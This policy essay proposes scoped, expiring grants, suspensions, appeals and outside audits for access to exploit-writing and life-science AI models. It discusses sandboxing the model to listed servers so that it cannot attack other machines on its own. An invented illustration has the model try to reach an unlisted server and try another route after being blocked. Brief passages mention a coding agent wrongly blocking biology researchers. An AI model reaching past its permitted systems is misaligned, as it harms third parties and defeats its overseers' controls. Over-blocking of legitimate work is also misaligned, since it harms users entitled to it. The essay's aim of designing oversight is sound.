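A water company with no security staff gains little from permission to use a powerful model. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and technical support for organisations that run essential services. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity action plan* argued in April for spreading defensive tools across society. According to TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders*, the plan named local governments and smaller infrastructure providers among the groups to reach.

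Money and training address a problem that vetting can't. But a poorly protected account with access to an exploit-writing model is dangerous. The differential-access proposal suggests having a security provider run the model and pass on the results. A water company, for example, would get a list of urgent repairs, and an attacker who broke into its systems wouldn't gain access to the model.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a policy blueprint from 21 October 2026, moves some of the burden away from applicants. It proposes that governments require AI developers, companies that host models, businesses that build on them and users to secure the systems they control. This is a sensible addition because the break-in at Hugging Face began inside OpenAI's own tests, and no customer had done anything wrong. The blueprint also supports stronger public institutions to test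 models before release.

OpenAI argues for granting access quickly because defenders have only a limited "window" before strong hacking tools become widely available. The argument has some force because open-weight models follow closely behind the leading ones, but OpenAI also sells the access it wants to spread. A company can decide faster by hiring more reviewers, and urgency is a much better reason to do that than to check less.

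### Grants for a named task, with an end date

A grant should name the holder, the task and the systems it covers. Uber wanted to draw maps for a watch, but Apple may have given it access to the whole screen. A narrow AI grant might let two named testers use a model to write and run exploits against 40 listed servers at one hospital.

Classifiers alone can't enforce such a limit, because an exploit's code often doesn't reveal where someone will use it. The tester would also have to run the model in an environment that can connect only to the listed servers. An attack from there on any other machine would fail, whether the tester or the model started it. A dishonest tester could still copy the exploit and use it elsewhere, so the limit protects better against a model that attacks unlisted machines on its own than against deliberate misuse by the tester.

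Penetration testers would object that they can't list everything in advance, because they often learn that a machine exists only after breaking into the one next to it. So it is better to limit a grant by system than by technique, and to let testers add a system the same day if its owner agrees. Testers normally agree with a client on which systems they may attack, so most of the extra work would be sharing that list.

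Grants should also expire, so that a holder like Uber can't keep one long after it stops needing it. The differential-access proposal suggests some grants could end when a specific job is done, such as repairing the flaws in one piece of software. For continuing work, a yearly renewal seems reasonable. The holder would explain what it had used the access for, and the AI company would check the explanation against its own records, because renewal wouldn't otherwise catch misuse like Facebook's.

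If grants have to be renewed, a backlog like those at Apple and Anthropic could cut off an honest holder in an emergency. For example, a bank could lose its tools during a break-in because a reviewer is busy. A holder that applies for renewal on time should therefore keep its access until the company decides, unless there is evidence of misuse.

### Approval for work on clients' systems

Anthropic requires testing firms to get separate approval before they serve clients, while OpenAI relies on the client's authorisation. OpenAI also has a partner programme through which vetted security companies use its models to protect their customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026).

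Separate approval is worth having, but testing firms could fairly complain that serving clients is their whole business. A firm that must wait for permission before each job may lose it to a rival using an open-weight model. But if nobody checked the clients once the service was approved, a criminal who posed as the target's owner would go unnoticed.

A compromise would be to approve the service once and have software check each client. The AI company could issue a code, and the client would place it on the servers or in the public records for its internet address. Website owners already prove control in a similar way when they get an encryption certificate. The check takes minutes and needs no reviewer. But it proves only control, not ownership, so an attacker who had taken over a server could pass it. A shared server would also need consent from whoever runs it.

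### Suspension, reasons and appeals

When something goes wrong, the AI company should suspend the smallest part of the grant that contains the problem, usually one user or project. Apple couldn't do this with Facebook's certificate, but OpenAI's projects and Anthropic's workspaces make it possible.

A narrow suspension is too weak if the organisation itself is responsible. Facebook's research programme wasn't the work of one rogue employee, and a company whose project is suspended can start another. The AI company should widen the suspension if the misuse spans several projects, if managers knew about it, or if the organisation won't cooperate. It may also have to suspend everyone briefly when it can't tell which account a thief has taken over.

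Holders who lose access need to know why, and so do rejected applicants, such as the start-up that Apple refused without explanation. To avoid helping criminals, the AI company could tell them only the category of the problem, such as an unverified employer or a request aimed at an unlisted system. In the rare cases where even the category could expose an investigation, only an outside reviewer should see it.

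Appeals need a deadline too. The EU requires an internal review board for some requests to Apple and gives it 30 working days, which is longer than many penetration tests last. For a suspension, the AI company could give reasons within one working day and have someone who wasn't involved in the suspension decide the appeal within five. Rejected applicants have less to lose from waiting, so a month would be reasonable for them. Access should normally stay off during an appeal, since criminals would otherwise appeal just to gain time.

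Even a prompt appeal may fail if the company that made the original decision also hears the appeal. Google gave way to Nextcloud only after press coverage. Outside review would give applicants who can't attract such coverage another way to challenge a decision. The differential-access proposal similarly suggests that a third party could run the approval process, especially where an applicant competes with the AI company.

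AI companies have a good argument against letting outside reviewers overrule them. Reviewers know less about the model, and the public will blame the company if a reinstated customer attacks a hospital. A workable limit would be to let reviewers overturn refusals for the lowest tier, but only order a new decision for the higher ones. The company would then have to explain any second refusal to someone who had read the file. It could still refuse in bad faith, but that would be harder to hide.

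### Checking the holder and checking the gatekeeper

In an audit of the holder, the auditor checks whether the customer is keeping to the grant by comparing the approved users and systems with records of who used the model and on which systems. Apple could have uncovered Facebook's research app this way, by checking whether the phones running it belonged to employees. Zero data retention makes this harder, but the customer could keep the records itself and show a sample to an auditor who has agreed to confidentiality.

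Auditing the gatekeeper means checking whether the AI company makes good decisions about access. A company can monitor its customers closely and still reject honest applicants, favour its business partners or leave appeals unread. Its own staff are badly placed to judge those decisions, so the auditor should come from outside.

The auditor could take a random sample of approvals and refusals, remove the names, and have other specialists decide them again. Frequent disagreement would suggest that the criteria are vague or that reviewers apply them unevenly. The auditor could also submit test applications, some with forged documents and some from real but little-known researchers who have agreed to help. The BBC tested Facebook's programme in a similar way. One test can reveal a weakness, but estimating how often false applicants get through requires many.

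Revocation needs testing as well. An auditor could ask the company to revoke a test account's access, then check whether the account can still reach the model through its old keys, its open sessions or any cloud service that also offers the model.

### What Apple, Google and the AI companies publish

Apple's first App Store transparency report, for 2022, counted about 6.1 million app submissions and 1.7 million rejections. Developers appealed 18,412 app removals, and Apple restored 616 apps, or about 3%. That could mean that Apple was nearly always right or that the appeals process rarely corrected its mistakes. Outsiders would need to review a sample of the cases to tell which. The report also doesn't count entitlement requests separately, so a developer waiting for the Family Controls entitlement can't use it to see how such requests are handled.

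Google reported that in 2024 it blocked 2.36 million apps that broke its rules, banned more than 158,000 developer accounts and prevented 1.3 million apps from getting unnecessary access to sensitive data. These figures measure how much Google enforced its rules, but readers can't tell much from them about how often it made mistakes without knowing how many appeals succeeded.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to publish how many people apply to its cybersecurity programme, or how many it refuses, removes and restores. OpenAI has given only rough figures for the size of its programme. Anthropic publishes counts of banned accounts, appeals and successful appeals, but only for its services as a whole. A security researcher can't use these counts to judge Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, because most banned accounts have nothing to do with it.

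Five figures would make the programmes much easier to judge:

| Figure to publish for each tier | What it would help to reveal |
|---|---|
| Applications and refusals, by size of applicant | Whether small firms fare worse than large ones |
| Typical and longest waiting times | Whether a backlog is acting as a refusal |
| Suspensions of users, projects and whole organisations | Whether the company acts narrowly |
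| Appeals, and how many succeeded because of an error or new evidence | How often the first decision was wrong |
| Time from the first known misuse to suspension | How quickly the company detects misuse |

Reporting only the number of refusals would be misleading. A company could present every refusal as an attack prevented, but most of the people refused in the hypothetical vetting calculation were honest.

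AI companies might object that the figures, particularly the time taken to detect misuse, would help attackers. They could publish detection time as a yearly average and give the details to the auditor. The highest tiers may also have so few members that reporting a single refusal would identify the applicant. In that case, companies could publish a range such as "fewer than ten". Neither problem justifies withholding all figures for the lower tiers, which have far more members.

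### An illustrative grant

The firm, the hospital and the dates in this illustration are invented. No company currently runs a grant in exactly this way.

1. **Day 1, application.** A five-person testing firm applies to use a model that writes exploits. It names its testers, shows two past reports with the clients' details removed, and explains how it keeps clients from using the model themselves.
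2. **Day 10, approval.** The AI company approves the firm's service for a year. The firm can't attack anything yet, because each job needs its own list of systems.
3. **Day 30, scope.** A hospital hires the firm and places the AI company's code on 40 servers to prove that it controls them. Two testers get access to those servers for two weeks.
4. **Day 36, suspension.** The model finds the address of another server in a file and tries to connect. The environment blocks it. A tester assumes there is a fault and tells the model to try another route, which also fails. The AI company suspends the hospital project, while the firm's work for a bank continues.
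5. **Day 36, reasons.** The company tells the firm which server the model tried to reach and when.
6. **Day 37, appeal.** The firm explains that the hospital had moved its booking system to the new server. The hospital confirms this and places the code there.
7. **Day 38, restoration.** A reviewer who took no part in the suspension restores access, adds the server to the list and extends the job by two days. The company records the suspension as correct on what it knew, and the appeal as successful because of new evidence.

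The hospital loses two days of testing, which matters if it is trying to find a flaw before an attacker does. The firm could have avoided the delay by asking about the server after the first blocked connection.

If the server had belonged to a supplier that hadn't agreed to a test, the company could have restored access to the original 40 and kept that server off the list. A tester who knew this and attacked the server anyway should lose access, and so should the whole firm if it ordered the attack. A dispute still open after five working days would go to the outside reviewer.

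### Would the same design work for biology?

OpenAI already makes capability grants to life scientists. Applicants to its general programme need a verifiable identity, an institution, authority to apply on the institution's behalf and a research purpose that fits its mission, according to OpenAI's *Trusted access for biology research*. A more selective programme is open to certain institutions that have service agreements with OpenAI. The company's models give these institutions more detailed answers on dual-use subjects but still block help with weapons, according to its *Life science research special access program*. OpenAI considers an applicant's biosafety as well as its computer security.

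OpenAI also has a specialised model, GPT‑Rosalind, for work such as drug research and planning experiments. At launch in April 2026, OpenAI reserved it for organisations with a legitimate research purpose and strong security, as Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reported. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* states that neither a subscription nor workspace membership automatically brings access. An organisation that OpenAI turns away may be eligible later, according to OpenAI's *Request access*.

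Like security workers, biologists get wrongly blocked. In the OpenAI forum thread *Codex becoming unusable for biology and bioinf research?*, csernab complained about the company's programming agent, and replies pointed to the separate application for biology. Someone who had already passed OpenAI's cybersecurity checks would have no reason to expect a second application. One complaint doesn't show how common the problem is, which is another reason to publish figures.

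Expiry dates, stated reasons, timed appeals and audits of the gatekeeper would all carry over to biology. Vetting would even be easier, because many universities have committees that review risky experiments. An AI company could ask for the committee's approval and limit the grant to the approved project. Independent researchers would again be at a disadvantage, although fewer of them can do serious laboratory work without an institution.

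A cybersecurity grant can be limited to named systems, but a biology grant can't be limited in the same way. A hospital can authorise an attack on its own servers, but nobody can consent for everyone a virus might infect. A grant could name one virus and one laboratory, yet a method for changing that virus may work on others, and the AI company can't restrict where the method is used as it can restrict an attack to a list of servers.

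Mistakes in biology are also harder to repair. A software maker can sometimes send out a fix within days, but a new vaccine usually takes far longer to develop and deliver. Some requests should therefore stay blocked in every tier, as requests for help with weapons are at OpenAI. For the rest, the company should suspend access on weaker evidence than it would need in cybersecurity, and suspend a whole laboratory if it can't quickly tell who was responsible. More scientists who did nothing wrong would lose access for a while, so prompt appeals would matter even more.

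Turning a dangerous answer about biology into a physical organism takes materials, equipment and skill. Companies that sell made-to-order DNA can check their customers and refuse suspicious orders, so an AI company's approval needn't be the only barrier. A software exploit can be used on a victim's computer without passing a similar check.

Strict rules would do the most harm during an outbreak, when a public-health laboratory might need detailed answers within hours. It is best to vet the laboratory beforehand. OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* offers free use of GPT‑Rosalind for work such as detecting outbreaks and developing treatments, and OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes access for vetted developers and government partners. A laboratory with a standing grant could agree in advance on which further questions it could ask in an emergency,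 who could declare the emergency, and when the extra access would end.
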